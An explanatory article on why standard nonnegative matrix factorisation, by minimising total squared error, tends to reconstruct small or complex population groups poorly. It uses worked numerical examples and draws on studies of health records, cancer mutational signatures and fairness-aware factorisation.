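# Why standard nonnegative matrix factorisation can reconstruct small population groups poorly

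## What does nonnegative matrix factorisation do, and what is a group's reconstruction error?

Nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF) summarises a table of nonnegative numbers with a few recurring patterns. In data about people, each row usually belongs to a person and each column to a feature, such as a diagnosis, a survey answer or the number of times a word occurs in a clinical note. NMF replaces the table with two smaller ones, one listing the patterns and the other recording how much of each pattern every person has. An algorithm chooses both to make the total error small. The total can be low even when the error is high for a small group, because a small group contributes little to it.

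Researchers use the method on health records, surveys and text. Kassab, George and colleagues (2026), in *Fairer non-negative matrix factorization*, mention medical fraud detection, grouping patients by their observable characteristics, and document clustering. Batty, Hayward and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term accrual of conditions following myocardial infarction*, followed 70,529 people in Wales after a first heart attack. Their table had a column for each of 289 acute and chronic conditions and a row for each year of each person's follow-up. They used NMF to reduce it to ten disease clusters, then assigned every patient to the cluster that dominated their record over time, including any patient whose conditions none of the ten described well. Patients in the worst cluster (repeat heart attacks, acute infections, kidney disease) died at 6.6 times the rate of those in the mildest, after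 adjustment for age, sex and other factors.

### Topics, weights and rank

Suppose a clinic counts, for four patients, the appointments in a year at which a doctor noted each of four complaints.

| Patient | Cough | Breathlessness | Low mood | Poor sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

We call this table X. Cough and breathlessness occur equally often in each patient, as do low mood and poor sleep, so the two patterns (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) are enough to describe the table. Patient 2's row is three times the first pattern plus the second, which gives (3, 3, 1, 1). The two patterns form the rows of a matrix H. A matrix W has one row per patient, listing how much of each pattern that patient has: (2, 0), (3, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 2). Multiplying W by H gives X exactly.

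Each row of H is a *topic*, and H as a whole is the *dictionary*. Each row of W holds one person's *weights*. The number of topics is the *rank*, written r, and the user sets it before fitting. The factorisation saves no space in this example, because X has sixteen numbers and so do W and H together. With 10,000 people, 300 features and ten topics, X has three million numbers while W and H together have 103,000, but their product only approximates X (X ≈ WH). The size of a weight is not meaningful by itself, because doubling a topic and halving everyone's weight on it leaves WH unchanged.

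"Nonnegative" means that W and H contain no negative entries. The model therefore builds a person's record by adding topics, never subtracting them, which lets people read the topics as syndromes or themes. Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026), in *Phenotypic Diversity in Multiple Sclerosis*, argue that this suits a disease in which new lesions add new deficits to old ones. They used a language model to mark 17 neurological features as present or absent in the notes of 577 patients, and settled on four topics, one of which combined cognitive and psychological symptoms with fatigue. They chose four because it made more clinical sense than three or five, although its fit was between theirs. *A Systematic Review of Topic Modeling Techniques for Electronic Health Records* (2026) lists sensitivity to the number of topics (the rank) and to data preparation among the main limitations of factorisation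 methods.

### Counting the error

The usual measure is the *Frobenius norm*, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The norm of X is written ‖X‖, and its square, ‖X‖², is the *energy* of the data. In the clinic's table, the four patients have energies of 8, 20, 4 and 8, so the total is 40. Standard NMF looks for the W and H that minimise the *squared error* ‖X − WH‖², which is the energy of the difference between the data and the reconstruction.

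The *relative error*, ‖X − WH‖ / ‖X‖, divides the reconstruction error by the size of the data so that tables of different sizes can be compared. It is 0% for an exact reconstruction and 100% for one that captures nothing, as when all the weights are zero.

This ratio is the square root of the fraction of energy lost, and the two are often confused. Without the second topic, the best reconstruction of patient 3's record, (1, 1, 1, 1), is (1, 1, 0, 0). This misses 2 of the 4 units of energy, so the relative error is √0.5, or about 71%. Likewise, a relative error of 50% means that a quarter of the energy is lost, and one of 10% means that a hundredth is lost. Papers report both squared and unsquared figures, so comparing two figures requires checking which kind each one is.

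Hier and colleagues report a relative error of 0.466 for their four-topic model, which means it misses about 22% of the energy (0.466 squared) and captures about 78%. However, they also report that their models with three to five topics captured only roughly 53% to 54% of the variance. The likely reason for the difference is that variance is measured from each feature's average, while energy is measured from zero. A symptom that almost every patient has adds a lot of energy but hardly any variance, so a model can capture much of the energy largely by reproducing what is common to everyone.

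Squaring also makes the units matter, so a laboratory value in the hundreds contributes far more to the error than a yes-or-no diagnosis. In *Towards a Fairer Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, the preprint of the 2026 article, Kassab, George and colleagues (2024) rescale every feature to the same norm before fitting. This puts the columns, but not the rows, on the same scale.

### Two groups, one dictionary

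Now split the patients into group A (patients 1 and 2) and group B (patients 3 and 4). The rows of X fall into two blocks, X_A and X_B, and the weights split in the same way, into W_A and W_B. The dictionary does not split. The squared error is then a plain sum over the groups:

‖X − WH‖² = ‖X_A − W_A H‖² + ‖X_B − W_B H‖²

W_A appears only in the first term and W_B only in the second. Once H is fixed, a patient's best weights depend only on H and that patient's record. Adding a thousand patients to the table could change the reconstruction of patient 4 only by changing H, so any competition between groups is over the dictionary.

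A group's reconstruction error is its own term in this sum, and its relative error is ‖X_A − W_A H‖ / ‖X_A‖. Dividing by the group's norm makes small and large groups comparable. The figures can be far apart. In the example, suppose the user allows one topic instead of two. Group A has 28 units of energy and group B has 12.

| The single topic | Energy missed in A | Relative error, A | Energy missed in B | Relative error, B | Total missed |
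|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 27% | 10 | 91% | 12 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 26 | 96% | 2 | 41% | 28 |
| (1, 1, 0.41, 0.41) | 1.3 | 21% | 7.4 | 79% | 8.7 |

Switching from the first topic to the second lowers group B's error but raises group A's. The third row shows the single topic with the lowest total error, a blend that leans towards cough and breathlessness. Its overall relative error is 47%, which does not describe either group's error. The multiple sclerosis model's error of 0.466 likewise covers all 577 patients, of whom 287 were Black and six were Asian. Those six could have almost any error without noticeably changing the overall figure.

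A group can have a high relative error even in a model of its own, because some groups are hard to summarise with r topics. The smallest number of topics that reproduces a group's data exactly is the group's *own rank*. Both groups here have an own rank of two, so a single topic cannot reproduce either group's data exactly. The error that comes from sharing a model is the *excess loss*, which is a group's error in the shared model minus its error in a model of its own.

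### Fitting the model

Minimising the squared error over W and H together is difficult, but minimising over either one alone is routine. With H fixed, finding the weights W is a least-squares problem with a nonnegativity constraint, for which good solvers exist. The same is true of finding H with W fixed. *Alternating minimisation* updates W and H in turn until the error stops falling. Each round finds every person's weights separately, then fits one dictionary to everybody.

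In 2000 Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, analysed a simpler recipe, the *multiplicative updates*, which remains in wide use; Batty and colleagues fitted their Welsh data with it. Written for people in rows (Lee and Seung put them in columns), it repeats two steps:

H ← H × (WᵀX) / (WᵀWH)

W ← W × (XHᵀ) / (WHHᵀ)

The outer multiplication and the division work entry by entry, and the raised T swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The fraction compares the data with the current reconstruction and exceeds 1 where an entry should increase. Each step multiplies nonnegative entries by nonnegative fractions, so the entries stay nonnegative. Lee and Seung proved that the error never rises from one step to the next.

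For the clinic's table, a starting topic of (1, 1, 1, 1) with weights of 1, 2, 1 and 1 gives a squared error of 12. The fraction for H is 9/7 for the first two features and 5/7 for the last two, so one step changes the topic to (1.29, 1.29, 0.71, 0.71) and reduces the error to 9.7. Further rounds approach the blend in the table above, which has an error of 8.7. If the topic starts as (1, 1, 0, 0) instead, the last two entries stay at zero, because each step only multiplies them, and the error never falls below 12. For that reason, people normally start from random positive numbers.

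Random starts bring a problem of their own. The squared error has no single valley that every descent must reach, and an algorithm may stop at a *local minimum*, a point that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. Even a perfect fit need not be unique. A geometric construction by Vavasis (2007), in *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization*, translates into a table with the rows (0, 2, 4, 2), (4, 2, 0, 2), (2, 1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 2, 1). Three topics reproduce it exactly, and apart from rescaling and reordering there are precisely two ways to choose them:

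- (0, 0, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0, 1)
- (1, 0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 2, 1)

The two dictionaries have no topic in common, and nothing in the error favours either.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Batty and colleagues ran their factorisation 100 times from random starts as a precaution. Hier and colleagues tried ten random starts and got the same four topics every time. Lu, Monsoor and colleagues (2026), in *An Exterior Method for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, compared the output of different algorithms in more than 400 experiments and found truly distinct local minima in only four. This is only partly reassuring, because they gave each competing algorithm nine starts, kept the best run, and let the algorithms run until they settled, in some cases for days. They also found that factors matched much less well when runs stopped even slightly short of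 a minimum. An analyst who uses one start and a default time limit has less reason for confidence. A group's error may also vary from run to run even when the total error hardly does. Kassab and colleagues report averages and standard deviations over ten runs.

No known algorithm removes the problem, and there is a theoretical reason to doubt that a fast one ever will. Vavasis proved that exact NMF is *NP-hard*. This means that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false, no algorithm can decide in reasonable time, for every table, whether an exact factorisation with a given number of topics exists. The approximate problem is also hard, because a method that always found the smallest error would find an error of zero whenever an exact factorisation existed.

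Finding the best factorisation can be hard even with few topics. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2011), in *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, showed that for any fixed number of topics, an algorithm can solve the exact problem in time polynomial in the size of the table. For approximate fits, however, their method only keeps the error below a bound and does not guarantee the smallest error. Vandaele (2026), in *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, proved that finding the best approximation is already NP-hard with two topics, a result that an AI-generated proof posted by Colbrook had also reached in September 2026. With one topic the problem is easy. These hardness results concern the worst case, and the experiments by Lu and colleagues suggest that everyday data are often easier to factorise. Even so, a group's measured error depends on the factorisation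 that somebody found, which may not be the best one.

Dropping the nonnegativity constraint removes this difficulty. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) also approximates a table by a few patterns and a set of weights per person, usually after subtracting each feature's average, but it allows both the patterns and the weights to be negative. A standard computation, the singular value decomposition, then finds the best approximation at any rank. PCA reconstructions are harder to interpret because they add some patterns and subtract others, and it is hard to say what a negative amount of coughing means. PCA has a clear advantage for studying groups, though, because the best shared fit can be computed, so a group's high error can't be the result of an unlucky starting point.

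## Why does minimising total error favour large groups?

A small group can have a high error even when an algorithm finds the best possible factorisation, because of the way squared errors add up. Suppose group A has n_A people and group B has n_B, and let e_A and e_B be the average squared error per person in each. The total that standard NMF minimises is then

‖X − WH‖² = n_A e_A + n_B e_B

The total error weights each group's average error by the group's size. If group A has 900 people and group B has 100, a change to the dictionary that raises A's average error by 0.01 lowers the total error only if it reduces B's average error by more than 0.09.

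This effect does not depend on nonnegativity. In *Towards Fair Unsupervised Learning*, Buet-Golfouse and Utyagulov (2022) write the same weighted average for a family of methods that includes NMF, PCA and k-means clustering. Xu, Yang and Wood (2026) also start from it in *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis*, and note that patterns chosen to be best on average "will typically not represent each group equally well". In their version, the analyst sets the weights, which need not match the sample sizes. Standard NMF has no such setting, so each group's weight is its share of the samples. If a hospital enrols 900 men and 100 women because of where it advertised, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, regardless of how many men and women have the disease.

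### Larger records count for more

People with larger values in their records also tend to have larger errors. To see the effect, let s_A and s_B be each group's share of the total energy, and let f_A and f_B be the fraction of its own energy that each group loses (the square of its relative error). Then

fraction of total energy lost = s_A f_A + s_B f_B

A person whose record is three times as large has nine times the energy, and so counts as much as nine people with the smaller record. In the clinic example, each group had two patients, but group A had 28 of the 40 units of energy. That is largely why the best single topic leaned towards cough and breathlessness. Rescaling every person's record to the same norm removes this effect, but the effect of headcount remains.

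Cancer researchers know this problem well from using NMF to find *mutational signatures*, the patterns of DNA changes that ultraviolet light and other causes leave in tumours. Each row of their table is a tumour and each column is a type of mutation. Some tumours have far more mutations than others. In *Supplementary Note 2* to their catalogue of signatures, Alexandrov, Kim and colleagues (2020) warn that the signatures of highly mutagenic processes sometimes absorb mutations that other processes caused, and also "bleed" into other signatures. With one of their two NMF programs, they therefore analysed most tumours without certain highly mutated ones, and analysed melanomas and other heavily mutated tumours separately.

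The NMF tool in *MutSpec*, a software toolbox for studying mutations in cancer, minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the gap between data and reconstruction, instead of squared error. Doubling both a record and its reconstruction doubles the divergence but quadruples the squared error. Large records therefore count for less than under squared error, though still for more than small ones. The divergence is also a sum over everyone in the table, so large groups have the same advantage from having more members.

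### Example 1: groups with nothing in common

Take 1,000 people and five features. Each person has exactly one feature, with a value of 1, so everybody's record has an energy of 1. Group A has 900 people: 300 with feature 1, 300 with feature 2 and 300 with feature 3. Group B has 100 people: 50 with feature 4 and 50 with feature 5. The best models at each rank give these errors:

| Topics | Relative error, A | Relative error, B | Total energy lost |
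|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 100% | 70% |
| 2 | 58% | 100% | 40% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 71% | 5% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The best three-topic model has one topic for each type of person in A. It reproduces A exactly and captures nothing of B, yet it loses only 10% of the total energy. Replacing one of A's topics with one for a type in B would recover 50 units of energy from B and lose 300 from A. A model fitted to B alone would need only two topics to reproduce it exactly.

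To prove that no better three-topic model exists, we need a lower limit on the error. The singular value decomposition, the computation behind PCA, breaks a table into perpendicular patterns and gives each one a *singular value*, whose square is the energy that the pattern accounts for. The *truncated* decomposition keeps only the r patterns with the largest singular values, so its squared error is the sum of the squared singular values it leaves out. *Descent methods for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Ho, Van Dooren and Blondel, 2008) starts from the Eckart–Young theorem, by which no combination of r patterns comes closer to the data, even with negative numbers allowed. An NMF with r topics is one such combination, so it can't have a smaller squared error.

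In Example 1 no two features occur in the same person, so the patterns can be the features themselves and the squared singular values are the headcounts 300, 300, 300, 50 and 50. With three topics, the error is therefore at least 50 + 50 = 100. The model with one topic for each of A's features has an error of 100, so it is optimal. The lower limit is 50 for four topics and zero for five, and topics consisting of single features reach both limits.

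The theorem also guarantees that the best approximation is unique if the smallest singular value kept is strictly larger than the largest one left out. With three topics, these values are 300 and 50, so every optimal model misses B completely, and a longer run or a better algorithm would not change that.

With four topics, two different solutions give the same total error because B's two types are equally common. The fourth topic can be feature 4 alone, which reconstructs half of B perfectly and the other half not at all. It can also be an equal blend of features 4 and 5, which gives everyone in B a relative error of 71%. B's error as a group is 71% in both cases, so even a group's own error can hide large differences between its members.

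This proof works because the truncated decomposition here has no negative entries. In general it has some, and the best NMF may then have a larger error than the limit. Vandaele points out that with two topics, a truncated decomposition without negative entries can always be converted into an optimal NMF. With more topics, we must also check that r nonnegative topics are enough to build it, as they clearly are in Example 1.

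### Example 2: groups that overlap

Different groups of people usually have something in common. Suppose there are two features, and each of the 900 people in group A has the record (1, 0), while each of the 100 people in group B has the record (0.8, 0.6). Every record again has an energy of 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The user allows one topic.

With two features, a record is an arrow on a flat page. A's arrow lies along the first axis, and B's points 36.9° away from it. A topic is a direction, and the model can reconstruct only arrows along that direction. The best reconstruction of a record of length 1 leaves an error equal to the sine of the angle between record and topic. If the topic lies θ degrees from A, the total squared error is

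900 sin²θ + 100 sin²(36.9° − θ)

At θ = 0 the topic fits A perfectly and B loses 36 of its 100 units of energy. Turning the topic one degree towards B increases A's loss by 0.27 units and reduces B's by 1.67, so the total loss falls. Turning it from 3° to 4° increases A's loss by 1.91 units and reduces B's by only 1.60, so the total rises. The total loss is smallest at 2.95°, where A's relative error is about 5% and B's about 56%. At that angle the model loses 33.5 of the 1,000 units of energy, or 3.4%. Group B has a tenth of the people but accounts for 93% of this loss.

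The best topic has no negative entries, so it is also the best topic for NMF. This is true of any table without negative numbers. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, the leading pattern in such a table's singular value decomposition can always be chosen nonnegative, because making a pattern's negative entries positive never reduces the energy it captures from the table. Ho and colleagues also show that with one topic, the only local minima are nonnegative patterns from the decomposition, and this table has just one. An algorithm that settles at a minimum has therefore found the best topic, so B's 56% is not due to an unlucky start.

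Changing the proportions of the two groups, without changing anybody's record, moves the topic:

| B's share of the people | Angle between topic and A | Relative error, A | Relative error, B | Total energy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3° | 0.5% | 60% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 3.0° | 5% | 56% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 6.3° | 11% | 51% | 6.1% |
| 30% | 10.1° | 18% | 45% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 18.4° | 32% | 32% | 10.0% |
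| 90% | 33.9° | 56% | 5% | 3.4% |

When the groups are the same size, the topic lies midway between them and both have an error of about 32%. (A min-max objective would choose this midpoint whatever the proportions.) When B is the majority, the two groups' errors swap. Neither record is harder to reconstruct, so the difference in error comes entirely from the groups' relative sizes.

As B shrinks from half of the people to 1%, its error almost doubles while the total loss falls from 10% to 0.4%. An analyst who looked only at the total loss would think the last model was by far the best.

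### Which patterns get a topic

In both examples, the best dictionary includes a topic if it removes more total squared error than any topic that could replace it. The amount removed depends on how many people have the topic's pattern, how large their records are, and how much of the pattern the other topics already capture. Group size matters only through these quantities.

The size of the records also affects which types the model covers. If everyone in B in Example 1 had a value of 2.5 instead of 1, perhaps because they see a doctor more often, each type in B would have 50 × 2.5² = 312.5 units of energy, while each type in A would still have 300. The best three-topic model would then cover both types in B and only one in A, so B's error would fall from 100% to zero and A's would rise from zero to 82%. With a value of 2.4, each type in B would have 288 units and the model would still miss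 B entirely. When groups have no features in common, a small change in the data can take a group from no reconstruction to a perfect one.

The model can reconstruct a larger group worse than a smaller one when the larger group's features overlap with another group's. For example, we can add to Example 2 a group C of 40 people who have only a third feature, with a value of 1, and allow two topics. One topic goes to the blend near A's direction, which leaves 33.5 units of energy unexplained in A and B. The second topic goes to C because that removes 40 units, more than the 33.5 it could remove from A and B. The model then reconstructs the 40 people in C perfectly, while the 100 people in B still have an error of 56%. If C had only 30 people, the second topic would separate A from B instead, and the model would miss C completely.

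Groups that share patterns also add to each other's weight. In a simulation by Kassab and colleagues, three groups had 500 records each. Groups 1 and 2 used the same three topics, apart from some noise in group 2, and group 3 used three different ones. When the model had no more than three topics, it typically reconstructed group 3 worst. Groups 1 and 2 together contributed 1,000 records to their shared topics, while group 3 contributed 500 to its own. If the analyst had labelled groups 1 and 2 as one group, group 3 would have looked like an ordinary minority, so the choice of labels can hide or reveal a minority without changing the model.

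Some algorithms apply the rule explicitly. The method in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization via Rank-One Downdate* (2008) builds the dictionary one topic at a time. It searches for a block of rows and columns that has a lot of energy and that a single pattern describes well, makes that pattern a topic, subtracts it from the table and repeats. On Example 1, it would reach the three blocks of 300 people before the two blocks of 50. Most algorithms fit all the topics together, so one topic can shift when another changes, but they minimise the same total error.

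Even after the large group's main patterns have their topics, minimising total error can give the next topic to a minor feature of that group instead of to the small group. Suppose that in Example 1, 60 people in A, 20 of each type, also have a sixth feature with a value of 1, and the user allows four topics, one more than A needed before. Using the fourth topic for the sixth feature reconstructs A perfectly and leaves B's 100 units of energy unexplained. Using it for one of B's types leaves at least 105 units unexplained: 50 from B's other type and about 55 from the sixth feature, because A's existing topics can capture only a little of it. The best four-topic model therefore still misses every feature that people in B have.

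Population geneticists have seen similar errors, in which a large group is split too finely and small groups are lumped together. In *Fast and accurate population admixture inference from genotype data*, Wang (2022) explains that STRUCTURE, the most popular program for inferring ancestry from genetic data, can split a large population into several clusters and merge small ones when it is run with default settings on heavily unbalanced samples. Wang adds that likelihood-based programs, including one that uses a least-squares form of NMF, have no correction for unbalanced samples and can also give inaccurate results. Wang's own program encourages large clusters because the number of clusters is fixed, so keeping a large population in one cluster leaves more clusters for small populations.

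This is supporting evidence at best, because STRUCTURE fits a probability model rather than minimising squared error, and Wang judges programs by how well they recover ancestry. Wang is also presenting a competing program. Still, the errors are what we would expect from the examples above.

### When a small group is safe

A shared model reconstructs a small group well if the group's records can be built by adding the large group's topics together. Suppose everyone in B had features 1 and 2 together, giving the record (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The three topics that reproduce A in Example 1 would then reproduce B just as well, whether B had 100 people or one. PCA can also subtract one topic from another, so it may reconstruct a small group well when NMF cannot.

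A small group that shares a large group's patterns is reconstructed well only if the model has topics for those patterns. Suppose group A has 500 people with feature 1, 300 with feature 2 and 100 with feature 3, and all 50 people in group B have feature 3. The two-topic model with the lowest total error covers features 1 and 2. It does not reconstruct anyone with feature 3, which is a ninth of A and all of B.

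When a small group shares some features with a large one, the overlap limits the small group's reconstruction error. In Example 2, B's relative error never exceeds 60%, however few people B has, because even a topic made for A alone captures 64% of B's energy. Such overlap is probably common in medical data, where most patients share some complaints. It is also misleading, because a model can reconstruct the shared complaints well and still miss what distinguishes the small group.

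A small group is also reconstructed well when the rank is high enough to reproduce everyone, as with five topics in Example 1. But real records vary in so many small ways that the error usually reaches zero only when there are about as many topics as features, and then the model no longer summarises anything. Alexandrov and colleagues make this point about their own tables, which have 96 types of mutation. A set of 96 signatures, each consisting of one type, would reproduce every tumour perfectly and reveal nothing about what caused the mutations. The user therefore has to settle on fewer topics, and the usual ways of choosing the number are based on the dataset as a whole.

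*MutSpec*, for example, lets the user try ranks from two to eight by default and compare several measures of quality. One is the *residual sum of squares*, the total squared error at each rank. People often look for a bend in its curve, where further topics stop reducing the error much. In Example 1 the loss falls from 70% to 40% to 10%, then to 5% and zero. The bend is at three topics, so a user who chooses the rank this way picks the highest one at which nobody in B is represented.

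Researchers can also lose a small group's patterns before fitting starts. *A mutational process signature and genomic alterations associated with outcome and immunogenicity*, a study of cancers that spread to the brain, removed mutations that occurred in fewer than 1% of samples to reduce noise, then chose the number of signatures using stability and reconstruction error. The filter is a sensible precaution against errors in the data, but it also deletes any feature found only in a group that makes up less than 1% of the samples. The fitted model's error doesn't include what the filter removed.

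### What the overall error reveals about one group

A low overall error does not guarantee a low error for a small group, as Kassab and colleagues note, and the energy formula shows how much room it leaves. The total loss is at least as large as B's contribution to it, s_B f_B, so

f_B ≤ (fraction of total energy lost) / s_B

Suppose a model has an overall relative error of 10% (1% of the energy lost), which most people would call a good fit. A group with 90% of the energy can then lose at most 1.1% of its own energy, a relative error of 10.5%, so the overall figure describes that group well. A group with 5% of the energy could lose up to 20% of its own, a relative error of 45%. The model might completely miss a group with 1% of the energy or less. Guaranteeing the 5% group a relative error below 50% would require an overall relative error below about 11%.

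Many useful models fit far less closely than that. The multiple sclerosis model described earlier lost about 22% of the energy, so it could entirely miss a group with a fifth of the energy. The formula gives only the worst case, and a small group may be fitted better than everyone else. The overall error is not enough to tell these cases apart, but calculating each group's error takes one extra line of code once the model is fitted.

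That calculation requires knowing the groups. When they are unknown, the residuals (the parts of the records that the model fails to reproduce) may help to find them. *A redefined InDel taxonomy provides insights into mutational signatures* studied small insertions and deletions in the DNA of tumours. For each type of tissue, it first fitted the common signatures. It then took the samples that these fitted poorly, clustered them by their residuals, and searched again within each cluster, finding between one and five additional rare signatures per cluster. In the second search, the rare patterns no longer had to compete with patterns that most of the samples shared.

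## Are groups with simple or complex structure reconstructed worse?

A shared model usually reconstructs groups with a complex structure worse than groups with a simple one, which a few topics can reproduce. If two groups have the same total energy, the group with fewer patterns has more energy in each one, so a topic used for that group removes more error. The complex group therefore gets its topics later. A simple group is reconstructed poorly when something else, such as a small headcount, leaves little energy in its patterns. In Example 1, the small group had only two patterns, and the best three-topic model missed both.

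### Two equal groups with different own ranks

Kassab and colleagues tested this on artificial data with twelve features and two groups of 500 people that have no features in common. Each person in the complex group has exactly one of features 1 to 6, chosen at random. Each person in the simple group has features 7 and 10, 8 and 11, or 9 and 12, also chosen at random. Every feature a person has takes the value 1. The complex group's data therefore has rank six and the simple group's has rank three. Kassab and colleagues fitted standard NMF with one to nine topics and averaged the results over ten random starts.

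The model reconstructed the simple group much better. The complex group had the higher excess loss at every number of topics. Its error was still large with six topics or more, although six are enough to reproduce it when a model is fitted to that group alone. Kassab and colleagues comment that reducing the simple group's error lowers the total error more efficiently.

The energies show how much more efficient it is. Because Kassab and colleagues rescale every feature to a norm of 1, each column has an energy of 1 and the table has 12 units in total, six for each group. A pattern in the complex group covers one feature and has 1 unit of energy. A pattern in the simple group covers two features and has 2 units. One topic can reproduce everyone who has a given pattern, so the best model first covers the three patterns worth 2 units and then those worth 1. That gives these relative errors:

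| Topics | Complex group, shared model | Complex group, own model | Simple group, either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 91% | 82% |
| 2 | 100% | 82% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 71% | 0% |
| 4 | 91% | 58% | 0% |
| 5 | 82% | 41% | 0% |
| 6 | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With six topics, for example, three go to the simple group and three to the complex group. The complex group loses 3 of its 6 units, a relative error of 71%. As in Example 1, no model can do better because the patterns have no features in common.

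In these ideal fits, sharing a model does not increase the simple group's loss. The complex group's excess loss rises from 9 percentage points with one topic to 71 with six, which is enough for a separate model to reconstruct that group perfectly, and then falls to zero with nine. An analyst who chose six topics because the complex group needs six would therefore maximise that group's excess loss.

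As with group B in Example 1, the 71% can hide large differences between the group's members. An optimal six-topic model can reproduce half of them perfectly and miss the rest, and which half may depend on the random start.

### Why the published averages differ from the ideal errors

The table gives the errors of the best possible models, while Kassab and colleagues averaged over runs that did not always find one. They note that the results for this dataset can vary a lot from run to run. The imperfect fits show most clearly at nine topics, where the ideal excess loss is zero for both groups but the complex group still had the higher average.

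Local minima can produce such a result. Suppose that in a nine-topic model, two topics have settled on the same simple pattern and each supplies half of it. Two more topics cover the other two simple patterns, which leaves five topics for the complex group's six patterns, so one topic has to blend two of them. The model loses 1 unit of energy, all of it in the complex group, whose relative error is 41% instead of zero. No small change to this model reduces the loss, so an algorithm that reaches it will stay there. The reverse arrangement, in which two topics duplicate a complex pattern and one topic blends two simple patterns, is not a local minimum, because a small change can improve it.

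With fewer topics, an imperfect fit can help the complex group. One local minimum with three topics has one topic for a simple pattern, one that blends the other two simple patterns, and one for a complex pattern. It loses 7 of the 12 units, compared with 6 for the best model. The complex group's error is 91% and the simple group's is 58%, compared with 100% and 0% in the best model. Averaging over runs like this one narrows the gap between the groups, although the complex group still has the higher error.

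### Energy per pattern

The number of patterns in a group matters because the group's energy is split among them. If energy E is spread evenly over k patterns with no features in common, each pattern has energy E/k. A much smaller group can therefore get its topics before a larger one if it has few enough patterns.

Suppose every record has an energy of 1 and nobody rescales the features. Group A has 600 people spread evenly over twelve patterns, so each pattern has 50 units of energy. Group B has 120 people spread evenly over two patterns, so each pattern has 60. The best two-topic model reproduces B exactly and captures nothing of A, even though A has five times as many people.

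A complex group is reconstructed better if a few of its patterns are much more common than the rest. In the artificial data before rescaling, each complex pattern has about 83 people and 83 units of energy, and each simple pattern has about 167 people and 333 units. The best four-topic model covers the three simple patterns and one complex pattern, so the complex group's error is 91%. If 300 of the 500 people in the complex group had feature 1 and the other 200 were spread over features 2 to 6, the fourth topic would cover those 300 people and the error would fall to 63%, even though the group's rank would still be six.

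In their preprint, Kassab and colleagues also describe a test that varied size and structure together, using 20 features and groups of 1,000, 500 and 250 people. The data for each of the two larger groups had rank three, and the smallest group's data had a higher rank. The smallest group had the highest excess loss with six to eleven topics. Its size and structure both put it at a disadvantage, so the result does not show how much each contributed. The test with two groups of 500 gives better evidence about structure because both groups are the same size.

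Even that test does not completely isolate the effect of the number of patterns. People in the simple group have two features each and people in the complex group have one, so before rescaling the simple group has twice as much energy in total. Rescaling equalises the totals, and each simple pattern then has twice the energy of a complex one because it covers twice as many features. If the simple group had only three features, one per pattern, all nine patterns would have 1 unit after rescaling, and nothing would make the best model favour either group.

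### Three equal groups, two of them alike

A group can also be reconstructed poorly when its structure is no more complex than that of the other groups. This happened to group 3 in the earlier simulation with three groups of 500. Groups 1 and 2 both use the pairs of features 1 and 4, 2 and 5, and 3 and 6. Group 3 uses the pairs 7 and 10, 8 and 11, and 9 and 12. Kassab and colleagues also add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every entry in group 2, then set any negative result to zero.

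The article is inconsistent about the groups' ranks. A figure caption gives groups 1 and 3 a rank of two, while the description of the data gives every group a rank of three. The rank must be three for the data as described, because each group has three separate patterns.

Noise also makes own rank a less reliable measure of complexity. Reproducing group 2 exactly takes twelve topics, as many as there are features, because the noise affects every feature independently. Yet the three underlying patterns reproduce the group with a relative error of only about 15%. Real records always contain some noise of this kind, so nearly every real group has a high own rank. A better measure of a group's complexity is how quickly its standalone error falls as topics are added.

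With up to three topics, group 3 had both the highest error and the highest excess loss. The energies predict this on the original scale. Each pattern shared by groups 1 and 2 occurs in about 333 people, and each of group 3's patterns occurs in about 167. Every person contributes about 2 units, so each shared pattern has about 667 units and each group 3 pattern has about 333. The best three-topic model therefore covers the shared patterns and leaves group 3 with an error close to 100%, whereas a model fitted only to group 3 would have an error of zero.

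Rescaling almost removes this advantage. It gives each column an energy of 1, however many people have the feature. Each pattern covers two columns, so it contributes about 2 units whether 333 or 167 people have it. Including the average effect of the noise, three topics that fit the shared patterns capture about 5.98 of the table's 12 units, and three topics that fit group 3's patterns capture about 5.97.

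The difference is so small that noise can decide which model is best. Kassab and colleagues set negative values to zero, so the noise outside a person's own pattern is never negative. Records in group 2 therefore contain small amounts of many other features, which makes blending patterns slightly more worthwhile. A model that gives two of group 3's patterns a topic each and blends the other four patterns into a third topic captures about 6.18 units, more than a model made only of the shared patterns. It reconstructs group 3 better than group 1, with errors of about 52% and 85% respectively.

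The published result is therefore easier to explain if the data were on their original scale, although Kassab and colleagues state that they rescaled the features of every dataset. They also report that standard NMF varied considerably between runs on this dataset too, so local minima are another possible explanation. Running their public code with and without rescaling would settle the question. The conclusion from the two-group test is safer because a simple pattern has four times as much energy as a complex one on the original scale and twice as much after rescaling.

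### What rescaling the features does to small groups

Rescaling keeps features with large values from dominating the error, but it can also change how much a group's size matters, as in the three-group data. If only one group has a certain feature, that feature's column has energy 1 after rescaling, however few people are in the group. In Example 1, rescaling gives all five features the same energy, so any three of them make an optimal three-topic model, and group B need not be the last group reconstructed.

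In Example 2, where the groups overlap, rescaling reverses which group is reconstructed worse. Only the small group, B, has the second feature, so rescaling magnifies that feature. The best single topic then gives the two features equal weight, which raises A's relative error from 5% to 71% and lowers B's from 56% to 51%.

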